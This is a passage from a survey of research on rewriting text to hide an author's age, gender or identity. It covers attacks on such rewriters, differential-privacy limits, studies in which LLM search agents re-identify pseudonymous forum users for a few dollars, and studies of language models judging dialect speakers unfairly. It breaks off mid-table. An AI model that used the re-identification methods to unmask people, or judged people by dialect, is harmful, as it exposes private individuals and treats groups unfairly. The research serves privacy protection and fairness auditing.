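Many rewriters choose their edits using a classifier on the author's side, called the *surrogate*. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, distinguish four levels of knowledge by how closely the surrogate matches the attacker's classifier. At the strongest level, *query access*, the author can test each draft on the attacker's classifier. They consider the weakest level, *surrogate access*, the most realistic.

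They tested the levels with their own system, ParChoice. It generates many paraphrases of a sentence by swapping synonyms, changing active to passive, expanding contractions and adding or correcting typos, then picks the one the surrogate scores as most typical of the other group. The table shows how often an attacker identified the gender of Yelp reviewers from single sentences.

| Author's knowledge | Surrogate's design | Surrogate's training data | Attacker's accuracy before | After |
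|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Same as attacker's | Same | 82% | 33% |
| Architecture access | Same | Different | 83% | 39% |
| Data access | Different | Same | 83% | 44% |
| Surrogate access | Different | Different | 83% | 47% |
| No surrogate, random paraphrase | – | – | 83% | 71% |

The attacker is a convolutional network in the first row and an LSTM in the others. Rewriting is less effective with less information about the attacker, but even surrogate access brought this attacker close to chance. As with A4NT's age results, scores well below chance give no more protection than scores at chance.

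Both of those attackers took words as input, as did the surrogates. A third attacker used Writeprints, a standard set of style measurements that includes average word length, punctuation and the share of each part of speech. With surrogate access, ParChoice lowered its accuracy only from 75% to 60%. Replacing the words that one classifier relies on evidently leaves much of the information that a different kind of classifier uses.

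Gröndahl and Asokan also retested A4NT on the Yelp sentences. It lowered the three attackers' scores only to 65–67%, though limited hardware had forced them to shorten its adversarial training. On blog sentences, A4NT lowered the scores from an already low 59–63% to 52–54%. This test doesn't contradict the larger effect that Shetty and colleagues found on whole documents, where weak evidence from many sentences adds up.

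Query access to a classifier can make a rewriter look far more effective than it is. In a test on texts by five authors, Gröndahl and Asokan used Mutant-X, a program that replaces words and keeps the changes that most reduce a given classifier's confidence in the true author. The classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is trained partly at random. Mutant-X fooled it on 60% of the documents, but only 17% after the same kind of classifier was retrained on the same data with different random choices. ParChoice fell from 47% to 20%. Karadzhov and colleagues' averaging system, which doesn't query a classifier, scored 13% before retraining and 20% after. The edits made with query access had probably exploited chance features of the original classifier.

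*Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild* (2021) instead assumes that the author has neither the attacker's model nor its data. The author trains a surrogate model on a corpus labelled by rough automatic rules. A program then finds the words that contribute most to the surrogate's prediction and replaces them with words that a language model suggests from the context. These replacements pushed the accuracy of attackers the program had never queried below chance, but only when the program skipped its checks that each replacement kept the meaning. With the checks on, fewer replacements qualify, so an author who wants to preserve the meaning gets weaker protection.

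### Attackers who train on rewritten text

The attackers discussed so far were trained only on ordinary writing. But anyone who can run a rewriter can also run it on thousands of texts by known authors and train a classifier on the results. *A Girl Has A Name, And It's* (Zhai, Rusert and colleagues, 2022) did this with 15 bloggers from the Blog Authorship Corpus. Its classifier, a random forest using Writeprints features, had to identify the author rather than an attribute. On unaltered posts it was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% for random guessing.

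Two programs, Mutant-X and DS-PAN, rewrote the texts to hide their authors. DS-PAN simplifies sentences by fixed rules, such as deleting text in brackets.

| Attacker's training texts | Accuracy on DS-PAN's output | Accuracy on Mutant-X's output |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| Output of both programs | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Output of the program the author used | 68.6% | 75.7% |

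An attacker who knew that the author had used Mutant-X regained nearly all the lost accuracy by retraining. One who knew only that the author had used either DS-PAN or Mutant-X regained about half of it for DS-PAN and three-quarters for Mutant-X. Attackers who retrained but were wrong about which program the author had used, or about whether the author had used one at all, were still no less accurate than an ordinary classifier on rewritten text.

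Gröndahl and Asokan had found the same weakness in the neural rewriters. They rewrote sentences by two bloggers, a teenage girl and an adult man, to make each blogger's resemble the other's. An LSTM told the original sentences apart 91% of the time. These are its accuracies on the rewritten sentences, averaged over the two directions.

| Rewriter | Attacker trained on original text | Attacker also trained on rewritten text |
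|---|---|---|
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 17% | 89% |
| Back-translation with style decoders | 15% | 71% |
| A4NT | 72% | 75% |
| ParChoice, guided by a surrogate | 44% | 90% |
| ParChoice, random paraphrase | 82% | 43% |

A4NT's small change doesn't show that it is robust, because it hadn't hidden much in the first place. Gröndahl and Asokan point to the last row, where retraining made the attacker less accurate. They suggest that random paraphrasing produces so many variants that the author's markers no longer stand out in the training data. But random paraphrasing resists retraining mostly because it hides so little. The ordinary classifier was still right about 82% of the randomly paraphrased sentences, so an attacker would keep using it instead of retraining.

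Picking the target style at random also gave only partial protection. With five bloggers and a random target for each rewrite, the attacker's average accuracy fell from 71% on the originals to 32%, but retraining raised it to 63%. Random targets would defeat reversal if the imitation were perfect, so the rewrites evidently kept traces of the true author's style that the retrained classifier could detect.

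Both studies concern identity, and neither retrained an attacker to recover age or gender from rewritten text. Retraining should work at least as well for attributes, because labelled examples are easier to get, since any member of a group will do, and the attacker has fewer options to choose between. But a defender could update the rewriter in turn, and Mutant-X had selected its edits against the original classifier, not the retrained one.

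### A stronger language model as the attacker

The held-out attacker used to test language-model anonymizers is usually a more capable model than the one that guided the edits. GRASP, which Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained against a small Llama model, did reasonably well against the much stronger GLM-5. Duan and colleagues tested their Llama 3 8B rewrites against the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and then against GPT-4o.

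| Method | Synthetic conversations: DeepSeek | GPT-4o | Posts about health: DeepSeek | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 44.4% | – | 49.4% | – |
| IncogniText | 12.3% | 14.1% | 12.8% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary adversarial loop | 19.5% | 19.9% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Loop with the arbitrator | 21.3% | 22.4% | 11.4% | 9.8% |

Switching attackers changed each result by less than four points, so the protection doesn't depend on using one particular attacker. Using a weaker rewriter didn't make the attributes easier to infer, either. When DeepSeek ran the ordinary loop itself, it could infer 20.6% of the attributes in the conversations from its own rewrites, slightly more than from Llama's. Llama deleted more, which compensated for its poorer judgment but lowered the utility score from 0.83 to 0.73.

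The attackers' true success rates are probably higher than the table suggests. Duan and colleagues scored guesses with a program that requires an exact match for sex, income and relationship status. For occupation and location, one answer must contain the other, so the program would reject *programmer* for a *software developer*. Frikha and colleagues' attacker scored 71.2% on the same number of synthetic conversations before anonymization, compared with 44.4% here.

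A small model can also miss clues that a larger one would use. Three annotators checked 200 of the clues the small attacker had raised. The Llama arbitrator had dismissed 4.5% of the genuine ones as unimportant, and an arbitrator based on Qwen2.5 7B had dismissed 14.3%. This count excludes clues the small attacker never noticed. DeepSeek and GPT-4o are also well behind the best current models, and unlike Zhai and colleagues' classifiers, neither had examples of the anonymizer's output to learn from. Attackers trained on such examples are the obvious next test for these systems.

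An attacker can also try to undo the edits instead of guessing an attribute. *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* reports a test on financial texts in which the attacker had to pick the removed phrase from a list of candidates. With 50 candidates, the attacker recovered 35.3% of the phrases protected by one comparison method, 41.4% of those protected by another, and 1.2% of those protected by the paper's own method, CROSS-MAP. The CROSS-MAP result is no better than picking at random if the true phrase is always on the list. The paper suggests that the comparison methods leave too much revealing context around each edit. An anonymizer that changes only the most obvious phrase runs the same risk.

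### A limit that covers every attacker

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee protection against future models or attackers with extensive background knowledge. No experiment can. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that does cover such attackers, including those who know exactly how the rewriter works. The rewriter has to choose its output partly at random, and for any two possible originals x₁ and x₂ and any output x′, the probabilities must satisfy

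Pr(x′ | x₁) ≤ e^ε × Pr(x′ | x₂)

In this *local* version, the author's own device adds the randomness, and nobody else needs to see the original. ε is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller ε means a stricter guarantee. At ε = 0, the output is independent of the original.

The guarantee also limits attribute inference. The probability that a woman's text is rewritten as x′ is an average over all the texts women write, and likewise for men, so the two probabilities also differ by at most a factor of e^ε. By Bayes' rule, reading x′ can change the attacker's odds by at most that factor. For an attacker who starts at 50%, this gives the following limits.

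| ε | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible confidence | 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 95.3% | 99.995% |

An attacker can't exceed these limits by retraining or using a stronger model, but can by collecting more of the author's posts, because the privacy budgets add up. Ten posts at ε = 1 each have a combined budget of 10.

But the definition covers any two originals, including "I support the bill" and "I oppose the bill". At ε = 1, a reader with no prior idea of the author's view could be at most 73.1% sure which of these the author wrote. A strict guarantee for the whole text therefore hides the message along with the attribute. The limit on rewriters in general was milder, since they could still hide everything that the meaning didn't reveal.

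One response is to protect each word separately. The program adds random noise to the word's vector and outputs the word nearest to the result. The guarantee is looser for words with very different meanings, so *sofa* is more likely to become *couch* than *volcano*. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum criticised this approach in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022). The words' privacy budgets add up, so a 16-word comment with ε = 1 per word has a total of 16, which allows the attacker's odds to change by a factor of nearly nine million. Each word is also replaced in position, so the output keeps the original's sentence length and much of its structure, which can reveal the author's attributes. Replacing words separately also produces bad grammar and changes the meaning.

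Mattern and colleagues proposed paraphrasing the whole sentence with a language model, which can change its structure and length. The randomness comes from sampling each word. If the model's scores for possible next words stay within a range of width Δ, and T is the sampling temperature, then each word costs at most

ε = 2Δ / T

With Δ = 10 and an ordinary temperature of 1, the bound on privacy loss is 20 per word, or 320 for a 16-word paraphrase. Raising the temperature to 200 would lower it to 0.1 per word, but the model would then choose its words almost at random. The paraphrases are more readable than word-by-word substitutions, but a meaningful privacy guarantee for a whole text would still make them much less coherent.

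In December 2025, Duan and colleagues compared their anonymizer with DP-BART-PR+, an encoder-decoder that adds noise to the encoder's output instead of to individual words. DeepSeek served as both the attacker and the judge for the rewrites of the synthetic conversations.

| Version | Attacker's success | Meaning (1 to 10) | Texts without invented information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 44.4% | 10.0 | 100% |
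| DP-BART-PR+ | 26.5% | 2.7 | 1.7% |
| Loop with the arbitrator | 21.3% | 7.1 | 94.8% |

The system with the formal guarantee hid less and damaged the text far more. Duan and colleagues ran it with ε = 2,500, so the guarantee gave no practical protection. The factor e^2500 has 1,086 digits, which means an attacker could become practically certain of any attribute without violating the guarantee. The protection in the table came from the garbling of the text. An ε of 1 would set a real limit, but it would require far more noise than the amount that had already reduced the meaning score to 2.7.

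## Does hiding demographic attributes make a writer anonymous?

A rewriter may hide an author's age and gender but still leave enough in the text to identify the author. Finding out which real person wrote a pseudonymous text is called *re-identification*. Knowing an author's attributes helps with re-identification because each one rules out everyone who doesn't share it.

### How attributes combine

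Suppose a country has 12 million adults. A post shows that its author is between 35 and 44 (one adult in six), a woman (one in two), from a particular region (one in twenty) and a surveyor (one in 500). The number of people who match is

12,000,000 × 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/20 × 1/500 = 100

Hiding an attribute removes its fraction from the product.

| Hidden attribute | People who still match | Gain in bits |
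|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – |
| Gender | 200 | 1.0 |
| Age band | 600 | 2.6 |
| Region | 2,000 | 4.3 |
| Occupation | 50,000 | 9.0 |

In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) define k as the number of people who match the attributes a text reveals, and measure privacy as log₂ k. Hiding gender only doubles k, while hiding a rare occupation makes it 500 times larger.

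This multiplication assumes that the attributes are *independent*, so that the share of women, for example, is the same in every age band, region and occupation, which is often false. Suppose the author is a midwife, midwives are as common as surveyors, and 98% of them are women. Then 200 people share the author's age band, region and occupation, of whom 196 are women and 4 are men. Hiding gender barely helps a woman, because her group only grows from 196 to 200 and an attacker would guess her gender from her job anyway. It helps a man much more, because his group grows from 4 to 200.

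To handle such cases, Zheng and colleagues multiply conditional probabilities:

k = n × P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) × …

Here n is the population and a₁, a₂ and so on are the attributes. In their system, BRANCH, a language model orders the attributes, decides which depend on which, and estimates each probability from the population statistics it has learned. For 73% of the test texts, the result was within a factor of five of the human annotators' figure. A model without this structure underestimated the size of the group because it treated autism and social anxiety as unrelated, although autistic people are much more likely to have social anxiety. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) points out that developers can use BRANCH's single number as a target when tuning a rewriter's instructions.

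Even when k is 1, a stranger online may not be able to name the author. Zheng and colleagues note that public databases rarely record such personal facts, so someone who already knows the author is most likely to make the match. This is less reassuring now that language models can search the web.

### What search agents use to name people

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) made pseudonymous profiles whose owners they could check. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and personal web addresses. An *agent*, here a language model that runs its own web searches, then tried to name each user.

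The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for nearly all the others. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, because people who link to their LinkedIn page may not care about anonymity and may reveal more. In a smaller test on 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, the agent named only 9. Many of them had discussed software work in general terms, without mentioning their employers or projects.

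A separate test measured how well an attacker could match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. An attacker can choose to answer only when it is confident, which raises precision but lowers recall, the share of people it finds. At 99% precision, the language-model system had a recall of 45.1%, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method that compares details such as employers and cities. Adding more candidate accounts made people only a little harder to find. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with all 89,000. Everyone in this test had an account to find, which a real attacker couldn't count on.

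In preparing the profiles, Lermen and colleagues kept six kinds of detail that they considered too broad to identify anyone on their own: institutions, demographics, interests, software tools, names of colleagues and names of local businesses. All six are content, so a rewriter that changed only style would leave them in. Hiding the eight attributes that Staab and colleagues' anonymizer covers would remove the demographics. It would probably also make the institutions and businesses less specific, because they suggest education, occupation and location. It could still leave the interests, tools and colleagues' names.

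The interviews in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) allow a more direct test of whether an attacker needs a person's writing style to identify them. Wen and Li collected facts from the public web pages of 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. GPT-5.4-mini then used these facts to write an invented interview with each person. The interviews therefore contain none of the writing style of the people they describe, yet each of the five best attackers named 47% to 48% of the people. Three models named 15% to 28% without searching the web. These people are easier to find than most, because they had all put facts about themselves online.

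Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 interviews in which at least one attacker had identified the interviewee. Without a defence, the attackers named the right person 75.1% of the time on average. Masking names and other obvious identifiers lowered this to 62.0%, and paraphrasing the masked text lowered it to 45.9%. The paraphrases changed only 1.5% of the characters, so a more thorough rewrite might do better, but Wen and Li attribute the attackers' remaining success to the facts of people's lives. Of the edits, replacing true details with false ones worked best, lowering the rate to 34.2%, though several attackers treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

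An attacker may not need demographics to identify someone. The Netflix Prize data, a release of film ratings without names, has long been used to test re-identification. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents identified 79.2% of people in the version of this test with the least information per person, while an older matching method identified 56.0%.

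Style matters more for people who publish a lot. The journalist Kelsey Piper reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, April 2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. It also identified her from a school progress report and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. It failed to identify friends who had published little under their real names, although it sometimes named other members of their social circle. Changing the style of a text might protect a writer like Piper, but only if it removed her personal writing habits as well as the markers of her gender.

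### How small leaks add up

Identifying one person among 12 million takes about 23.5 bits of information (log₂ 12,000,000). If each post reveals a tenth of a bit and the clues are independent, 235 posts are enough. A rewriter that halves that amount only raises the number to 470 posts, which an active user will eventually reach. Real clues overlap, so a second mention of the same town adds nothing, but a habit of style becomes easier to measure each time the author repeats it.

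Lermen and colleagues split the histories of Reddit users who discuss films in two and tried to match the halves. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Several posts together can also reveal something that none of them reveals alone. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of posts about a favourite snack shop, a metro station on the way home and a late delivery, shown in a screenshot, which together may narrow down where someone lives. They created 50 fictional users with posts and pictures, and 63.4% of the attributes these users leak can be inferred only by combining several posts. They planned the leaks themselves, so this figure doesn't estimate how often such leaks occur on real accounts.

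Some of an author's posts usually reveal more than others. Khan and colleagues found that deleting the posts their profiler had cited reduced the accuracy of its guesses far more than deleting the same number of random posts. An author who can't rewrite everything should therefore start with the most revealing posts.

### Rewriting a whole history together

A program that rewrites posts one at a time can leave the same faint trace in each of them. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, designed a system, AAST, that chooses the new versions as a set:

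1. A model condenses each post into a summary that keeps its main meaning.
2. A language model writes four new posts from the summary, and the program discards the two closest in style to the original.
3. The program divides the author's posts into two bundles and picks a version of each post by its effect on the whole bundle.

In the third step, it looks for versions that give a low value of

L = 0.6 × (similarity to the author's other bundle) − 0.4 × (similarity to other users' bundles)

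The second term uses the eight most similar bundles by other people. A low value means that the author's two bundles look as if different people wrote them and that each resembles other people's bundles.

Ma and colleagues tested AAST on 250 Reddit users' posts about financial hardship. The attacker received a bundle of one user's rewritten posts and ranked all 250 accounts by how well each account's other rewritten bundle matched it. The table shows how often the true author was among the top eight, which would happen 3.2% of the time by chance. The two rival systems, JAMDEC and *Keep It Private* (Bao and Carpuat, 2024), rewrite each post separately.

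| Version of the posts | 1 post per bundle | 8 posts | 16 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.6% | 100% | 100% |
| *Keep It Private* | 17.6% | 86.4% | 97.8% |
| JAMDEC | 8.4% | 41.6% | 74.8% |
| AAST | 3.6% | 31.8% | 60.7% |

With one post, AAST reduced the attacker's success to about chance, but with 16 posts the attacker still succeeded more than half the time. *Keep It Private* gave almost no protection with 16 posts. When Ma and colleagues removed AAST's third step, which chooses the posts as a set, the attacker did better and the quality of the text hardly changed, so that step helps.

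AAST used the attacker's neural network to choose its versions, which might have made it look more effective than it was. But a separate classifier based on sequences of letters and words identified the author even less often (22.4% with 16 posts, compared with 79.2% on the originals).

Ma and colleagues don't present AAST as complete anonymization, because topics and events can survive the rewriting. In one of their examples, the rewritten post still names the author's disease. Their attackers compared writing across 250 accounts and didn't search the web, so the test doesn't show how well AAST would work against agents like those of Lermen and colleagues. Blending in can also harm other people, since an attacker may blame a post on someone who writes similarly.

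### Hiding the details that single out one person

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* introduced AURA in May 2026, a system that deals with the content of a single long text. A language model with web search reads an interview, starts from the usual eight attributes, and adds any other details that could identify the person, such as an unusual research project.

Next, AURA runs a version of the adversarial anonymization loop, but only to find the passages that need to change. A model then writes several sets of replacements for those passages and leaves the rest of the interview unchanged. Two further checks measure what an attacker could still infer from each version and how much useful information it has lost. Among the versions that aren't too specific, AURA picks the most private one, breaking ties in favor of the version that lost the least useful information.

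The test used 53 real interviews about people's use of AI at work. An earlier search agent had linked each interview to a particular person or a small group. The table shows how many of the 53 each attacker could still identify. The last column gives the share of useful information that a language model could recover. Each item of information pairs a fact about the interviewee with a point from the interview. GPT-4.1 rewrote the text for both versions of AURA and for adversarial anonymization.

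| Version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and similar identifiers removed | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| Adversarial anonymization | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes only | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, eight attributes and other identifying details | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| Word-by-word differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

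Hiding eight attributes protected most of these people, but 15% to 26% remained identifiable. Hiding the other details as well lowered this to 0% to 11%, with almost no further loss of information. With only 53 interviews, a difference of three or four interviews could be due to chance, though the difference was in the same direction for all three attackers.

A version of AURA built on a downloadable Qwen model did about as well (2, 7 and 2 interviews identified) and kept 76.1% of the information. An author could run that model privately, but in the experiment a different model with web search chose which details to hide. AURA gives no formal guarantee against stronger attackers.

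### What a writer still gains

Re-identifying a writer requires something to match the text against, such as a web page or other writing by the same person, while inferring the writer's attributes requires only the text. Claude could not name Piper's friends, but a model could presumably still have guessed their age or gender. For people with little public writing, hiding attributes may therefore matter more than hiding identity.

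Many harms are also possible without knowing the writer's name, including the harassment and ad targeting that concerned Reddy and Knight. Peng and colleagues treat exposing an attribute as a harm in itself. Their score multiplies how precise each correct guess is by how sensitive the attribute is for that person, so revealing a minority sexual orientation can count much more than revealing that someone is heterosexual.

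If an attacker identifies the author, hiding some attributes no longer helps. A LinkedIn page will show the author's occupation and often suggest their age and gender, however well the rewriter hid them. It is much less likely to mention an illness or how the author voted, so hiding these can still protect the author.

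## Who benefits when group markers are removed from text?

People who defend these tools often mention whistleblowers, activists and journalists. These writers mainly need to keep their identity secret, and rewriting protects that poorly against attackers who can search the web or compare long histories. Hiding an attribute can still matter a lot when there are few suspects. Suppose 40 employees could have leaked a memo, and five of them are women. A cover note that reads like a woman's cuts the list to five, which gives the employer three bits of information. Among millions of people, knowing the writer's gender gives only about one bit. Researchers have mostly tested rewriters on blogs, reviews and forum posts, so it is hard to say how well one would protect a real source.

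Rewriting is more likely to help someone who wants to avoid harassment on a forum, because a harasser often has only a few messages to go on and may not run a classifier. But the experiments measure what a classifier can infer, not whether the author receives less abuse. Rewriting only partly protects people from profiling by advertisers, who can also use location and browsing data.

### Sharing text for research

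Researchers who publish interviews or posts need to protect the people who spoke or wrote in them while keeping the text useful. AURA's test on real interviews is the best evidence that this is possible, since few people remained identifiable and the text kept most of its useful information.

In Europe, such a text also has to meet a legal standard to count as anonymous. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to anonymous information, which Recital 26 defines as information that doesn't relate to an identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the holder of the data or by anyone else, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Pseudonymised text, which can be linked back to its author with separately stored information, remains personal data, at least for whoever holds that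 information.

Hiding demographic attributes is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this standard, which concerns identity. A note can be anonymous even if it is obviously by an elderly man, as long as nothing connects it to a particular man. A text that hides all eight usual attributes is still personal data if a search agent can identify its author for a few dollars. Because the standard refers to available technology, a text that was anonymous in 2020 may not be now.

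### Asking a chatbot for advice

A chatbot may change its advice based on the group it infers from a user's writing. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested this with 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They placed each conversation before a question whose answer shouldn't depend on who asks, such as whether an employee can refuse to let an employer track their phone. Then they compared the answers that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave to different groups.

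In some subject areas, the models' answers to more than half of the questions differed measurably between Black and white users or between women and men. Chance alone would produce such a difference for about 5% of the questions. The rates for medical and legal advice probably overstate how often answers differ in everyday use, because Kearney and colleagues selected the questions on which the models were least certain. Most of the differences were small. The largest average difference in recommended salary was just over $400, and salary differences didn't always favour the group one might expect. Llama 3, for example, recommended higher salaries to women than to men. More worryingly, the models were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor about the same symptoms.

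Rewriting the question would not have helped here, because every user asked it in the same words and the markers were in the earlier conversation. Starting a new chat with the chatbot's memory off would be easier than rewriting the whole conversation.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled a user's race by first name, by an explicit label, by an earlier conversation, or by wording the question in African-American English. Across 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2, the results depended heavily on the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, one signal led the model to favour Black users and another led it to favour white users.

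OLMo 2 never identified the writers of African-American English as Black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. Adversarial anonymization stops editing once an attacker can no longer guess the attribute, so it may leave in wording that still changes the answer. Hiding race should still help somewhat, because in most of the combinations the model's own guess about the user's race also predicted its answer.

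Providers could address part of this themselves. Panda and colleagues found that instructing models to abstain when they lack evidence greatly reduced how often they guessed users' demographics. But OLMo 2's results suggest that fewer guesses wouldn't always lead to equal answers.

### How models judge dialect

The effect of dialect is much larger when a model judges the writer. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the *matched guise* technique from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. The researchers gave language models the same message in African-American English ("they be feelin too real") and in Standard American English ("they feel too real") and asked about the writer without mentioning race.

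The three oldest models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, associated the African-American version most strongly with adjectives including *ignorant*, *lazy* and *stupid*. All the models, including GPT-4, tended to match its writers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive. Training with human feedback had apparently changed the models' descriptions of the group but not their associations with its dialect.

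Newer models have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts in both dialects. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African-American English.

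| Question | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 |
| Is the writer educated? | −69 |
| Is the writer hireable? | −31 |
| Is the writer intelligent? | −18 |
| Is the message angry? | +15 |
| Is the message toxic? | +9 |

The texts' informality may partly explain the first result, but it doesn't explain why a writer should seem less intelligent when the content is the same. Törnberg added the dialect features systematically, and a real applicant would probably use fewer, so the penalty may be smaller in practice.

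In a separate experiment with names, the models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to check but not the bias against dialect. An employer who hides names but leaves the writing unchanged might therefore remove Black candidates' small advantage while leaving a large dialect penalty in place. Ranking candidates against each other may increase that penalty. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found the bias in both single and paired judgments and, as its title indicates, more of it in pairs.

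### Blind assessment

The case for blind assessment, in which the assessor judges work without knowing who did it, predates language models. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) cites a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries. In these experiments, researchers sent employers matched applications and found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination. In one experiment with over 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered employers' reply rate by 2.1 percentage points.

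Removing the name is enough when it is the only marker. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test of five models on 60 Japanese résumés with male or female names. The models favoured women. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, while an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. However, the name filter caused GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the filtered requests.

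Real résumés contain markers besides names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 résumés without names, written for jobs in Singapore, with 40 versions of each. The versions differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, none of which the jobs required. Models identified the intended ethnicity and gender with F1 scores above 0.9. Gemini 3 Flash needed the languages to infer ethnicity (its F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.13 without them) and mostly used activities and hobbies to infer gender.

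Tan and colleagues then had 18 models compare each version with one that omitted these details. The win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 6.5 points on average, and Chinese men most often came first. Asking for a short explanation with each decision raised the average gap to 7.2 points, so it is not a reliable safeguard. The markers were deliberately stereotypical (building PCs for men, baking for women), so the experiment shows that models can favour some groups based on such clues, but not how often they do so in real hiring. An employer could remove these markers by deleting the section that contains them whenever the job doesn't require it.

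Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work histories, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and in a few descriptions that are harder to delete, such as "technical lead" for the man and "people manager" for the woman. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

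A follow-up with 300 résumés and four models tested the two kinds of marker separately. The male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in four of eight cases, and the male-coded descriptions raised it in all eight. Removing only the name would therefore leave much of the gap in place. A rewriter could replace *empathetic* with a neutral adjective, but *people manager* may accurately describe the applicant's job. If so, changing it to *technical lead* would make the description false, though *team leader* might be acceptable.

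The evidence is less clear for essays. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o score essays by American school students and, separately, guess each student's gender and first language. Its scores showed more bias between native and non-native speakers when it had guessed the first language correctly. On some topics, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were also larger when it recognised them as non-native. Recognition may not have caused the errors, because an essay with many signs of a second language may be harder to score for other reasons. GPT-4o also wasn't especially good at guessing first language. Its definite answers were right 75% to 87% of the time, but native speakers wrote about 93% or more of the essays on five of the six topics.

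The findings on gender are also mixed. Keita and colleagues' models favoured men, while the models that read Japanese résumés favoured women. An applicant rarely knows which model an employer uses, so she can't tell whether hiding her gender will help. Blind assessment is easier to justify as a rule for everyone than as advice to an individual applicant.

### Does rewriting reduce the bias?

Törnberg's matched texts give a rough idea of what a perfect rewriter could achieve, though a real one would make mistakes. The Standard American version has the same content as the original, so a writer who could produce it would gain about 31 points in hireability.

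Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, tested automatic rewriting on questions about website and app privacy policies. A language model translates the question into Standard American English, a second prompt produces an answer, and the first model checks that the answer fits the original question. With GPT-4o-mini, the largest difference in score between any two of six varieties of English fell from 0.093 to 0.025 on one set of questions.

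Translation can't explain all of the improvement, because the score for questions already in Standard American English also rose, from 0.394 to 0.601. But when the prompts included worked examples, the gap for DeepSeek-R1 grew slightly, from 0.064 to 0.073. Instructions alone may help even less. In one test in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), the model was still 6.9 points less accurate on questions in African-American English after being told to take dialect into account.

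Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested whether style pooling, which rewrites text towards what groups share (intersection) or a blend of their styles (union), makes a classifier fairer. The classifier had to decide from blog text whether the author was a student or worked in the arts. In the most unbalanced training set, 95% of the students were teenagers and 95% of the arts workers were adults, so the classifier could learn to treat teenage writing as a sign of being a student. They measured the *true positive rate gap*:

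gap = P(classified as student | teenage student) − P(classified as student | adult student)

The classifier was trained on original posts and tested on rewritten ones. If it recognised 90% of teenage students but only 36% of adult students, the gap between the two groups would be 0.54. The parameter γ is the strength of the extra penalty on words that the groups use unequally.

| Version of the test posts | 95% imbalance: accuracy | Gap | 80% imbalance: accuracy | Gap |
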